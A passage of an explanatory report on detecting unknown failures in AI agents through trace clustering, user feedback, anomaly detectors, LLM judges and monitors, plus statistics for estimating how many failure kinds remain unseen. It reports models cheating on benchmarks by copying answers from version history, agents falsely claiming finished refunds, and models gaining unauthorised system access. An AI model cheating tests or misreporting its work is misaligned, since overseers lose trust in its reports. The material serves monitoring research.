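|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 and 14 other models | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks and on the original tasks | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder and four other models | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

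The problem in Commit0 was previously unknown. This benchmark removes code from a real project and asks an agent to write it again, but the project's version history still contained the original. Zhong and colleagues noticed a cluster of version-history commands that was distinctive to MiniMax-M2.5, and found that the model was looking up the original code and copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. On the other two benchmarks, Hodoscope rediscovered known exploits.

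The SWE-bench exploit also involved reading the answer from a project's history. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that did this and asked whether the behaviour was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the known exploit and asked again, it recognised the problem immediately. This was only one model judging one example, and a newer model might do better. But the mistake is understandable, because programmers read a project's history all the time, and doing so was cheating here only because the history contained the answer.

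Giving a judge examples of what to look for doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench clusters and added them to the judges' instructions. Two weaker judges improved somewhat, but a stronger one got worse. With false alarms held at 5%, the share of cheating runs it caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on those particular tricks and reason less broadly.

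The positions in the table show when a reviewer would see a problem action, assuming the reviewer would recognise it. Zhong and colleagues also tested the method without the comparison between groups, simply favouring dense areas within the group under study. This made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the first problem moved from position 4 to 62. The first problem still came at position 1 on Commit0 and 4 on SWE-bench. The summaries mattered more on SWE-bench, where removing them moved the first problem from position 3 to 31.

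All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, where different models attempt the same tasks and researchers can fix a flaw and rerun the test. In live use, the customers and their requests also differ between groups, so many of the highlighted differences will have nothing to do with the agent. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Running Hodoscope on 11,855 actions cost about $35, so analyzing the refund agent's 10,000 daily order lookups would cost roughly $30 a day, and probably less because they are short.

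### Would these methods find the merged accounts?

Clustering would work only if the right information went into the embeddings. If the shop grouped whole conversations, it would probably get clusters about kettles, shoes and late parcels, with the merged accounts scattered among them. *Taxi* gives an example of this from agents that reviewed security warnings. Text patterns grouped the agents' steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error, while embeddings grouped the same steps by what the code was about.

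Hodoscope's summaries deliberately omit the subject matter, which here would also remove the evidence of the failure. Hodoscope instructs the summarising model not to describe the content of successful output, so an order lookup that returned an empty list with a success code would probably get the same summary as one that returned five orders. The shop would have to change the instructions so that the summary mentions an empty result.

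With that change, the empty lookups should form a cluster much like the failed searches that Taxi's users found. Another experiment in *Taxi* found a mistake even closer to the refund agent's. A decision model picked out steps that looked like errors, and the system built categories from them. One family of categories covered agents drawing conclusions from a failed or empty lookup, which three of the four models did 3 to 6 times per 1,000 steps. At the shop, though, the agent is right about 270 of the 300 customers a day whose list is empty, because they really have no orders. Someone would still have to read enough of the cluster to notice that some customers describe their purchases in convincing detail.

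A comparison could separate the two kinds of customer if the shop chose suitable groups. If it compared two versions of the agent, merged accounts would fail equally often in both, and Δ would be close to zero. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses its advantage when a problem is equally common in every group, and that very rare problems may not form a visible cluster. Comparing runs from before and after the first mergers would show a small difference, with empty lookups rising from 270 to 300 a day, or from 2.7% to 3.0% of runs.

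Comparing accounts with and without a value for "merged_into" would reveal far more. The engineers could find this comparison without suspecting mergers if a program split the runs by each recorded account field in turn and listed the largest differences. With hundreds of fields, some differences would arise by chance, so the engineers would still need to read a few runs behind each one.

Old clusters can also hide new failures. Suppose the shop built its clusters in September, before it merged any accounts. Taxi assigns new steps to existing clusters until someone publishes a new set, and *Taxi* warns that an old set "can force a stale lens on new data". The merged-account lookups in November would join the old cluster of customers with no orders, which someone had already judged harmless. Text patterns and decision models can leave a step unassigned, which helps when behaviour is unlike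 anything seen before, but an empty lookup would still match the old category. The shop therefore needs to rebuild its clusters from time to time and keep reading a few recent runs from the clusters it thinks it understands.

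## Can an automatic monitor recognise a bad run that fits no known description?

Clusters and comparisons reduce how much a person has to read, and a monitor that flagged bad runs as they happened would save much of the reading that remains. A team can set up a monitor to check for a known failure, but detecting a failure nobody has thought of requires some general sign of trouble, such as an annoyed customer, a message from the agent that it is stuck, an unusual run, or a language model's assessment that something is wrong.

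### What users do

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts users' negative reactions to a chatbot into four groups: repeating or rephrasing the request, correcting a mistake, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, and asking for clarification. A monitor can look for all of these without knowing what went wrong.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes such a monitor, built at Amazon. It gives a language model the whole conversation and a list of signs of dissatisfaction, including thumbs-down ratings, abandoned sessions, repetition, corrections and failed tool calls. The model decides whether the user was dissatisfied and gives a confidence score. If the score is high enough, or the trace contains an explicit sign such as a tool error, the run goes to a second model that looks for the cause.

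Users' reactions are valuable because users often know something the model doesn't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 real answers that users had objected to and asked two models to improve them, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. The smaller model went from 26% to 53%. These percentages are approximate, because a language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

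They then looked at the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. A strong LLM judge, which saw the question and both answers but not the feedback, preferred the fixed answer in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The refund agent's customers likewise know things that a judge doesn't. For example, a customer with a merged account knows that she bought a kettle, and nothing else in the run shows it.

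However, people often object to what agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Yet an LLM judge rated 87.5% of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so much of this pushback must be ordinary steering. Some objections also reflect only one user's preferences. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a model judged that 47.9% of the feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest included cases like a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned that it should be vegan.

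Other users say nothing. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often abandoned a conversation because they didn't know they could give feedback. More experienced users sometimes started over or switched to another model. The shop's records look much the same whether a customer gave up or got what they wanted.

Users also can't object to errors they can't see. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agents, describes fluent, self-consistent replies that misstated what the agent had done. Users noticed the misstatements only if they compared the reply with the log of tool calls.

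Suppose a third of the shop's merged-account customers write again within a week, compared with 5% of everyone else. An alert on every repeat message would flag about 509 of each day's runs, and only 10 would involve merged accounts. Comparing repeat rates for different outcomes would work better. Among the 300 customers a day who hear that they have no orders, about 8% would write again. Over a month, that is roughly 700 people instead of the 450 expected at the 5% rate, a large enough difference to justify reading some of those runs.

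### What the agent reports about itself

A harness can give the agent a tool for reporting that it is stuck or unsure, or let it hand the task to a person. Like a complaint, such a report can be useful even if the problem fits no existing category. But agents don't often volunteer one. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured what agents report when they fail, using 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program checks the final database state. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 753 (44%) ended with the agent admitting that it couldn't finish, handing over to a person, or asking whether to proceed. In 616 (36%), the agent claimed to have completed something it hadn't, such as a refund that was not in the database. The rest were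 ambiguous.

When an agent reports a problem, someone should probably read the run, but when it reports success, the run may still have failed. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False claims made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The checking may explain the low share, but this is only one domain, with 15 false claims.

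Small changes to an agent's situation can make its reports much less reliable. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The step was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments. Because the researchers made both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Timing also mattered. Agents gave a required report in their final reply 99.0% of the time, but gave two kinds of report due during the work only 43.7% and 57.4% of the time.

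*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An agent repeatedly made changes meant to raise conversion, typically the share of a website's visitors who buy something. It predicted an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the change had no effect or made things worse. Because the prediction was always positive, a monitor couldn't use it to tell the failed cycles from the successful ones.

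A "stuck" button wouldn't help with merged accounts, because the agent isn't stuck. It has a valid list and a rule that covers it. The shop could instead ask the agent to record any conflict between what the customer says and what a tool returns, without judging its own work. In a merged-account run, the note might be "customer describes buying a kettle in May; lookup shows no orders". The agent would write similar notes about people who had bought from another shop, so staff would still have to check each one. But if the agent wrote the notes reliably, staff would have at most about 300 runs a day to check instead of 10,000.

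### How far a run departs from successful ones

An anomaly detector learns what successful runs look like and flags those that differ, so it needs neither examples of failure nor anyone's opinion of the run being checked.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this on 660 airline and retail runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and succeeded in only 64 runs. Their main detector uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the neural network, just before each step. It works as follows:

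1. Record the activations before every step of the successful runs, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number.
2. For step t of a new run, with activations h(t), compute how far each of the d numbers lies from its mean, in standard deviations, and combine these distances:

   z(t) = ‖(h(t) − μ) / σ‖ / √d

3. Score the whole run by its most unusual step, the one with the largest z(t).

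The vertical bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Dividing by √d makes scores comparable between models of different sizes. When scoring a successful run, the researchers left it out of the reference.

The comparison of detectors uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

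| What the monitor scores | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from those in successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Sequences of tools not seen in successful runs | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| LLM judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 |

Counting the steps detects failures better than every other method except the one that uses activations. But run length isn't a dependable sign of failure, because failed runs had longer transcripts than successful ones in the airline tasks and slightly shorter ones in the retail tasks. In a related comparison, the text-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, evidently because the detector had been responding partly to how the customer wrote.

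Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and handed the task back. These runs look almost normal, because the calls before the stop are ordinary and in an ordinary order, and a missing step leaves no trace for a detector to find. The repetition detector's tool-call counter found repeats in only 27% of failed runs, compared with 14% of successful ones. For the 73 failures without a tool error, pooled from two sets of runs, the activation detector's AUROC fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), so it was probably better than chance, but perhaps only just.

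A team usually can't use activations if it reaches its model through another company's API. Even with activations, the shop would struggle to detect merged accounts. About 270 customers a day really have no orders, and their runs belong in any reference set built from successful runs. A merged-account run looks almost identical to theirs, so it wouldn't stand out.

The reference would also include some merged-account runs, since nobody has marked them as failures. This is a smaller problem, because when Naagarajan and Streif deliberately mixed failed runs into the reference, the activation detector worked about as well even when failed runs made up 30% of it.

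### What an LLM judge can tell from a trace

An LLM judge can interpret the content of a run, so in principle it could recognise a mistake that leaves the shape of the run unchanged. The Mistral judge in the table did worse than chance, and its yes-or-no verdicts marked 99% of the runs as failures. This result comes from one small model with one prompt, but Advani found similar difficulties more widely.

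Advani tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, as judges on 295 runs from tau2-bench, using five different prompts. The judges had to tell false claims of success from real successes. The highest AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. That judge scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

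The judges seem to have relied on how agents ended their conversations. They were much more likely to accept a failed run if the agent confidently claimed success at the end than if it admitted failure. A far simpler program, trained on labelled runs to recognise telltale words and word pairs, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If staff reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using this program's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. But the program needs labelled examples of the failure, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round. It is therefore a poor candidate for finding new kinds of failure.

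Newer models have done much better on another benchmark. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), several judges assessed 292 runs of agents using websites. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.933 at recognising success, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 0.918, so the ceiling of 0.65 doesn't apply to judges in general. Better models probably don't fully explain the higher scores, because a decision model with only 4 billion parameters reached 0.887. The web tasks may leave clearer evidence of success or failure in the trace.

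A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful flags. At the standard threshold, Subramanian's percentages imply that Opus 5.5 missed only 6 of 200 failures but flagged 42 of the 92 successful runs. A different threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. The judges were poor at detecting side effects, which are unwanted changes an agent makes along the way. On the 0-to-100 F1 scale, Opus 5.5 scored 30.0 for side effects, compared with 89.6 for looping. Looping is visible as repetition, but recognising a side effect requires knowing what the agent should have left alone.

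How much of the run a judge sees, and what it has to check, can matter as much as the model. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a support desk that handles refunds and put one fault into each of 300 otherwise correct runs. In some, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged.

A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Its input was the same in both cases, so it had no way to tell them apart. When Mohammadi gave the same 14-billion-parameter model the full trace and told it to check each step, the model flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

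This is an impressive result, but the judge had the desk's written procedure and a list of the six fault types, so it was checking for known failures. It also caught only 9 of the 50 cases in which an invented promise was added to the reply, even though unsupported claims were on its list.

The shop could apply Mohammadi's comparison to merged accounts by pairing each run with one from a customer who really had no orders. The two traces would differ only in what the customers wrote. If the customer with the merged account writes only "I'd like a refund for my kettle", the judge has no evidence to tell the runs apart, and a more capable model won't help. A step-by-step check would also pass the run, because the agent followed its procedure.

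### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. Suppose the 30 merged-account runs are the only bad ones among the day's 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 2% of good ones. Then:

- real flags: 0.90 × 30 = 27
- false flags: 0.02 × 9,970 ≈ 199
- share of flags that are real: 27 / 226 ≈ 12%

This share is called precision, and unlike AUROC, it depends on how common failures are. If 10% of runs were bad, the same monitor would have a precision of about 83%. For half the flags to be correct at the shop's actual failure rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only 0.27% of good runs.

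Naagarajan and Streif did a similar calculation for a detector that combined three signals. It caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of the runs it flags are failures, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. At the shop's 0.3% failure rate, it would flag about 1,016 runs a day, of which 19 would be failures.

Small tests can easily miss this problem. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag about 359 of the shop's runs every day. Mohammadi therefore says 100 correct runs are too few to approve the judge for live use.

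Even at 12% precision, reading flagged runs is much better than reading runs at random. Someone only has to recognise a new kind of failure once to discover it. An engineer who read 25 of the 226 flagged runs would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one merged account, compared with 7% for 25 runs chosen at random from the whole day. But the engineer would have to stay alert through many harmless runs, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. If the shop used the flags to block replies, however, it would hold up 199 good answers a day to stop 27 bad ones.

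The 90% is also a generous assumption. Teams can measure how often a monitor catches kinds of failure they already know about, but it may catch unknown kinds much less often.

### Wu's observer

Wu's operator had found about 70% of the personal assistant's silent failures by reading what it sent. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes an attempt to automate some of that reading. The observer runs each morning and looks for fail-plausible output, where the system has turned an error into a believable report. It first checks the text for five fixed signals, most of which come from particular past incidents:

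| Signal | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Error text | Error codes, retry messages or phrases like "Bad JSON" in text meant for the user |
| Overconfident sourcing | A blog or social media post presented with words like "research shows" |
| Known fabrications | Exact phrases from earlier invented reports |
| Forced comparisons | Claims that "X is essentially Y" across different fields, without a label for the strength of the evidence |
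| Empty structure | The same filler three or more times, headings with no text under them, or separators in place of values |

If any signal fires, an LLM judge reads the output. It checks whether the sources support the claims, whether the output answers a question nobody asked, whether it treats error messages as news, and whether it has the form of a report but no content. The judge must quote its evidence word for word, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the output. If none are left, the observer treats the output as clean. This stops invented quotations from counting as evidence, though the judge could still misread a real one.

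The observer can read only what the assistant sends. Wu reviewed 24 past incidents and found that this output showed the failure fully in 3 of them and partly in 5. The other 16, including jobs that never ran and backups that the operating system blocked, left the observer nothing to read.

Wu then tested the five signals, without the judge, on 14 sample outputs. They caught all 6 known failures and flagged none of the 4 sound reports, but they missed all 4 failures of new kinds. These included an invented conference acceptance and an error that the model had paraphrased without its error code. An invented acceptance reads just like a real one, so a fixed signal has no distinctive wording to match.

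The observer has flagged little in live use. A trial run wrongly flagged repeated star ratings from about ten sources, and Wu fixed that the same day. The observer then ran for 26 days without the power to affect anything and raised no flags. In late July, Wu allowed its verdicts to lower quality scores and alert the operator. It produced no verdicts in the following 12 days of usable data. Wu had committed in advance to treating such a result as a lack of evidence, so the paper reports the observer's live precision as undefined. Another 56 daily records, up to 5 October, also contained no verdicts.

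Failures continued during those weeks. On 18 August the operator noticed that a nightly report contained an invented credibility label and rated a social media source too highly. None of the five signals covered either mistake, so Wu added a sixth that day. In September the operator discovered that, over about five months, two jobs had saved 327 notes containing only a command option instead of their intended content. The notes were in a part of the system that the observer doesn't read.

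### The observer's own failures

The observer also had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the study. For five days it scanned three disabled jobs while its log showed success. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact report and, because that sample ended mid-word, flagged the report as truncated. Its automated tests wrote fake failures into the real records about three times a day for roughly two months.

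Two of the failures would have made the live trial meaningless. The program that started the observer never loaded the setting for live mode, so switching it on would have done nothing. Wu found this while checking the switch beforehand. Once the switch worked, the observer added its verdicts to the daily report only after the program had prepared the material for scoring. The verdicts therefore didn't affect the score, contrary to the report. An audit caught this on the first live day.

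People found these failures by auditing the code, investigating odd results and reading the observer's reports sceptically. The observer's normal checks caught none of them, although the operator got a useful clue from a warning in one of its reports. In late September, Wu found an eleventh failure, in which the observer had been reading only the last section of a source that ran more than once a day.

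### What such small numbers can support

If the test cases were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would extend down to 54% where the signals caught 6 of 6 cases, and up to 60% where they caught 0 of 4. These intervals overlap, so judging from the counts alone, the signals might be equally good at detecting both kinds of case.

But Wu designed the signals around the known failures and chose the new ones because no signal covered them, so neither result gives a detection rate for future failures. The 6 of 6 shows that the signals work as designed, and the 0 of 4 confirms that they don't happen to catch other things as well. The quiet live period shows that the observer didn't flood the operator with false alarms, but there may have been nothing to catch, or the observer may have been unable to catch it.

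The ten failures are better evidence for their claim, that a monitor can fail silently, because one example is enough to prove it. They don't show how often other teams' monitors fail this way. Wu and Claude built the observer and judged its results, as in the earlier study, and the evidence still comes from one system with one operator.

The results also give almost no evidence on whether an LLM judge could recognise a new kind of fabrication. The offline test left out the judge, and the judge never ran during the 12 live days because no signal fired. In normal use, it runs only when a fixed signal fires, so it can't catch a new failure that triggers none of them. Wu's software has an option to run the judge regardless, off by default to save money. Turning it on for a random sample of unflagged reports would be a cheap way to find out what the judge can do.

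## How many kinds of failure are still unseen after a review?

After reviewing a sample of its agent's runs, a team needs to know how much it has probably missed. If the sample is random, it contains some information about the unseen failures. Most methods for using this information come from medicine and ecology, and nearly all of them can be done on a pocket calculator.

### The chance of meeting a failure at least once

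Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of runs, and a reviewer reads n runs at random. Each run is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects a fraction p of runs at least once, the chance of missing it in all n reviewed runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, must equal 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n ≈ 3/p. The merged accounts affect 0.3% of runs, so a 95% chance of seeing them requires reviewing about 1,000 runs.

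| Share of runs affected | Runs affected per day at the shop | Chance of meeting it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 3% | 300 | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 26% | 998 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | about 30,000 |

These chances apply to one kind of failure. If the agent had 20 separate kinds, each occurring in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of them.

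### When a review finds nothing

The same equation also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when n random runs contain no failure. The limit is about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three", which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons reporting operations without any deaths or complications.

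*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts 100 low-risk heart patients in beds without heart monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Similarly, after 100 clean runs, the shop could still be having 300 bad ones a day. The rule also applies to failures nobody named in advance. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 1,000 random runs, the limit of 0.3% covers every failure the reviewer would have recognised.

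### The share of failures that belong to unseen kinds

Suppose the shop's review found 400 failures of 20 kinds. Eight kinds occurred once, four occurred twice, and the other eight occurred more often. The team wants to know what share of the agent's failures belongs to kinds the review didn't find.

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, answered the equivalent question about animal species, using a formula that Good credited to Alan Turing. According to Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, the two had developed the method to break German ciphers during the Second World War. The reasoning is short:

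1. Imagine that the team reviews one more failure, making 401.
2. The last failure is of a new kind exactly when its kind occurs only once among the 401.
3. In a random sample the order doesn't matter, so the last failure is as likely as any other to be one of those single occurrences.
4. The chance of a new kind is therefore the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of failures. The count for 400 failures will be almost the same as for 401, so the estimate is 8/400, or 2%.

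The estimated share of failures that belong to unseen kinds is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of failures reviewed. For the shop, this is about 2%, so the next 100 failures should include roughly two new kinds.

The estimate depends on the number of kinds seen only once, which is small. Another 400 failures from the same agent could easily have included five or twelve such kinds, which would put the unseen share at about 1% or 3%, respectively. Mathematical guarantees are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the formula to facts in training data, restates a bound that holds for any distribution. For 400 failures and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 26 percentage points. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of failures, so the typical error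 for 400 failures is under 5 percentage points.

### A lower bound on the number of kinds

Unseen kinds that account for 2% of failures could be few or many. The Chao1 estimator, which Anne Chao published in 1984, gives a minimum. Chao and Colwell derive a close relative of it from Turing's formula, and the same steps work here:

1. The unseen kinds together make up about 2% of failures.
2. If failure 401 belongs to a kind seen once so far, that kind now occurs twice. The four kinds seen twice account for 8 of the 400 failures, so by the same argument as before, the kinds seen once make up about 8/400, or 2%, of all failures. There are eight of them, so each averages 0.25%.
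3. A kind that hasn't appeared should be, on average, no more common than one that has appeared once.
4. At 0.25% each or less, it takes at least eight unseen kinds to make up 2%.

The shop's agent therefore has at least 28 kinds of failure. With f₂ as the number of kinds seen twice, the minimum number of unseen kinds is f₁²/(2f₂). (The full formula also multiplies this by (n − 1)/n, which makes no practical difference here.)

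The bound is nearly exact if the unseen kinds are about as common as those seen once. If they instead average 0.01% of failures each, there are 200 of them, and the sample would look much the same. Efron and Thisted (1976) had this problem when they studied Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once. Efron and Thisted estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more, and pointed out that no upper bound was possible. The Chao1 formula applied to their counts gives only about 24,000 unseen words.

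Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, likewise found that confidence intervals for the number of kinds are necessarily one-sided, with a lower limit but no upper one. This matters when reading statistical software output. For the shop, the interval that Chao and Colwell describe would run from about 22 to 58 kinds. That range shows how much the lower bound might vary by chance, so 58 isn't a ceiling on the number of kinds.

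### Deciding when to stop reading

Böhme brought these methods into software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs, hoping to make it crash. Böhme treated each input as an animal and each route it took through the code as a species. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
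| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Routes seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated share of routes found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new route | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

An engineer who judged by the last row would have stopped testing at 12 hours and continued at 24. The estimates supported the opposite decision each time, and they were right, since another six days of testing found only about 2% more of the routes.

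People who review traces often rely on something like that last row and stop when new runs add no new categories. But if the last 20 runs added none, then by the rule of three, up to roughly 15% of runs could still contain new kinds of failure. The number of kinds seen only once is a steadier guide because it uses the whole sample.

The team can also use this estimate to decide whether to keep looking for new kinds of failure. If the next failure has a 2% chance of being a new kind, the shop must review about 50 more failures to find one. If 5% of runs fail and staff read runs at random, they must read about 1,000 runs to find those 50 failures, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes per run.

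Chao and Colwell describe a stricter rule, under which review continues until every known kind of failure has appeared at least twice. By their formulas, the shop would need about 420 more failures to find 90% of the estimated 28 kinds, and about 1,800 more to satisfy the stricter rule. The 1,800 figure is very rough. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that a related forecast can become unstable once the extra sample is larger than the original.

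In Böhme's example, the estimated minimum turned out to be too high. The 12-hour estimate implied about 6,370 routes in total, but after a week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. This is probably because AFL changes its inputs based on what it has found, while the formulas assume that each species stays equally common throughout. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work showing the opposite error, in which existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs with fuzzers that use such feedback.

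### Estimates for language models

Researchers have applied species statistics to several features of language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model could produce but hasn't yet. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) is closer to the shop's problem. It postulates that within one field of use, the number of named failure kinds grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed, so each doubling of the sample would add about the same number of kinds. The evidence for this is thin, because existing lists of LLM errors give the final number of kinds but not how quickly they appeared. A team could test the claim on its own data by shuffling its reviewed failures and counting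 the kinds after 50, 100, 200 and 400.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approach rare failures differently. A request that produced a good answer once might produce a bad one if the model answered it 1,000 times. They call the share of bad answers the request's elicitation probability. These small probabilities matter at scale, because 10,000 requests with a 0.01% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad answer. The method forecasts the worst request in live use from a much smaller test:

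1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by repeated sampling or by computing the model's probability of a particular bad answer.
2. Convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against log n, where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in live use, and convert the score back into a probability.

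Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test prompt had reached a probability of 0.5, which is when a team would need a forecast.

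The method needs someone to name the behaviour first, so it suits failures that are known but haven't yet occurred. It also assumes that the test requests resemble the live ones. It wouldn't help with merged accounts, because repeating a request varies only the model's answer. Only customers with merged accounts get the false reply, and they get it almost every time. A test on 100 ordinary customers would find a failure rate of zero for each of them, leaving no line to extrapolate.

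### Where the estimates go wrong

Reviewers can count only the failures they recognise. Böhme compares this to a net that doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh. If a reviewer passes every merged-account run as a success, none of those runs is among the 400 failures, so they don't affect the 2% or the 28. If the reviewer recognises one in five of these runs as failures, it takes about 5,000 runs, instead of 1,000, to have a 95% chance of finding the problem.

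Two reviewers can estimate how many bad runs they both missed by reading the same runs separately. Suppose one marks 30 bad runs and the other marks 24, with 18 on both lists. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first also caught 75% of all the bad runs, there are about 40 in total. Together they marked 36, so both probably missed about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same failures, as they would if neither could see the account history.

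The estimates also describe only the period under review, so a review before the mergers couldn't have predicted the merged-account failures. A new model or prompt can change the failures as abruptly. The team can check for such changes by comparing each new batch with the forecast. If the team expects two new kinds in the next 100 failures and finds six, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce at least six in under 2% of cases.

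Runs often aren't independent either. Suppose that for two of the four kinds seen twice, both failures came from the same customer trying again. If the team counts each kind once per customer, there are ten kinds seen once and two seen twice, and the minimum rises from 28 kinds to 45. Ecologists have the same problem with herds, and Chao and Colwell recommend counting the places or occasions where a species appears instead of individual animals. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes varying the unit of counting to test the estimate. If the team gets very different estimates when it counts by run, by customer and by day, it shouldn't trust any of them much.

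The estimated total depends heavily on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. Splitting one of the kinds seen twice into two kinds seen once raises the minimum from 28 to about 38, while merging two of the kinds seen once instead lowers it from 28 to about 23. Both choices may be reasonable, so the estimate is more useful for tracking one team's progress under fixed definitions than for comparing agents.

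Finally, the 2% measures how common the unseen failures are, not how much harm they do. A random review would have had to cover about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. For failures this rare and serious, running a targeted search or limiting what the agent can do is a better use of time than reading more runs at random.

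### Is it enough to read 100 traces?

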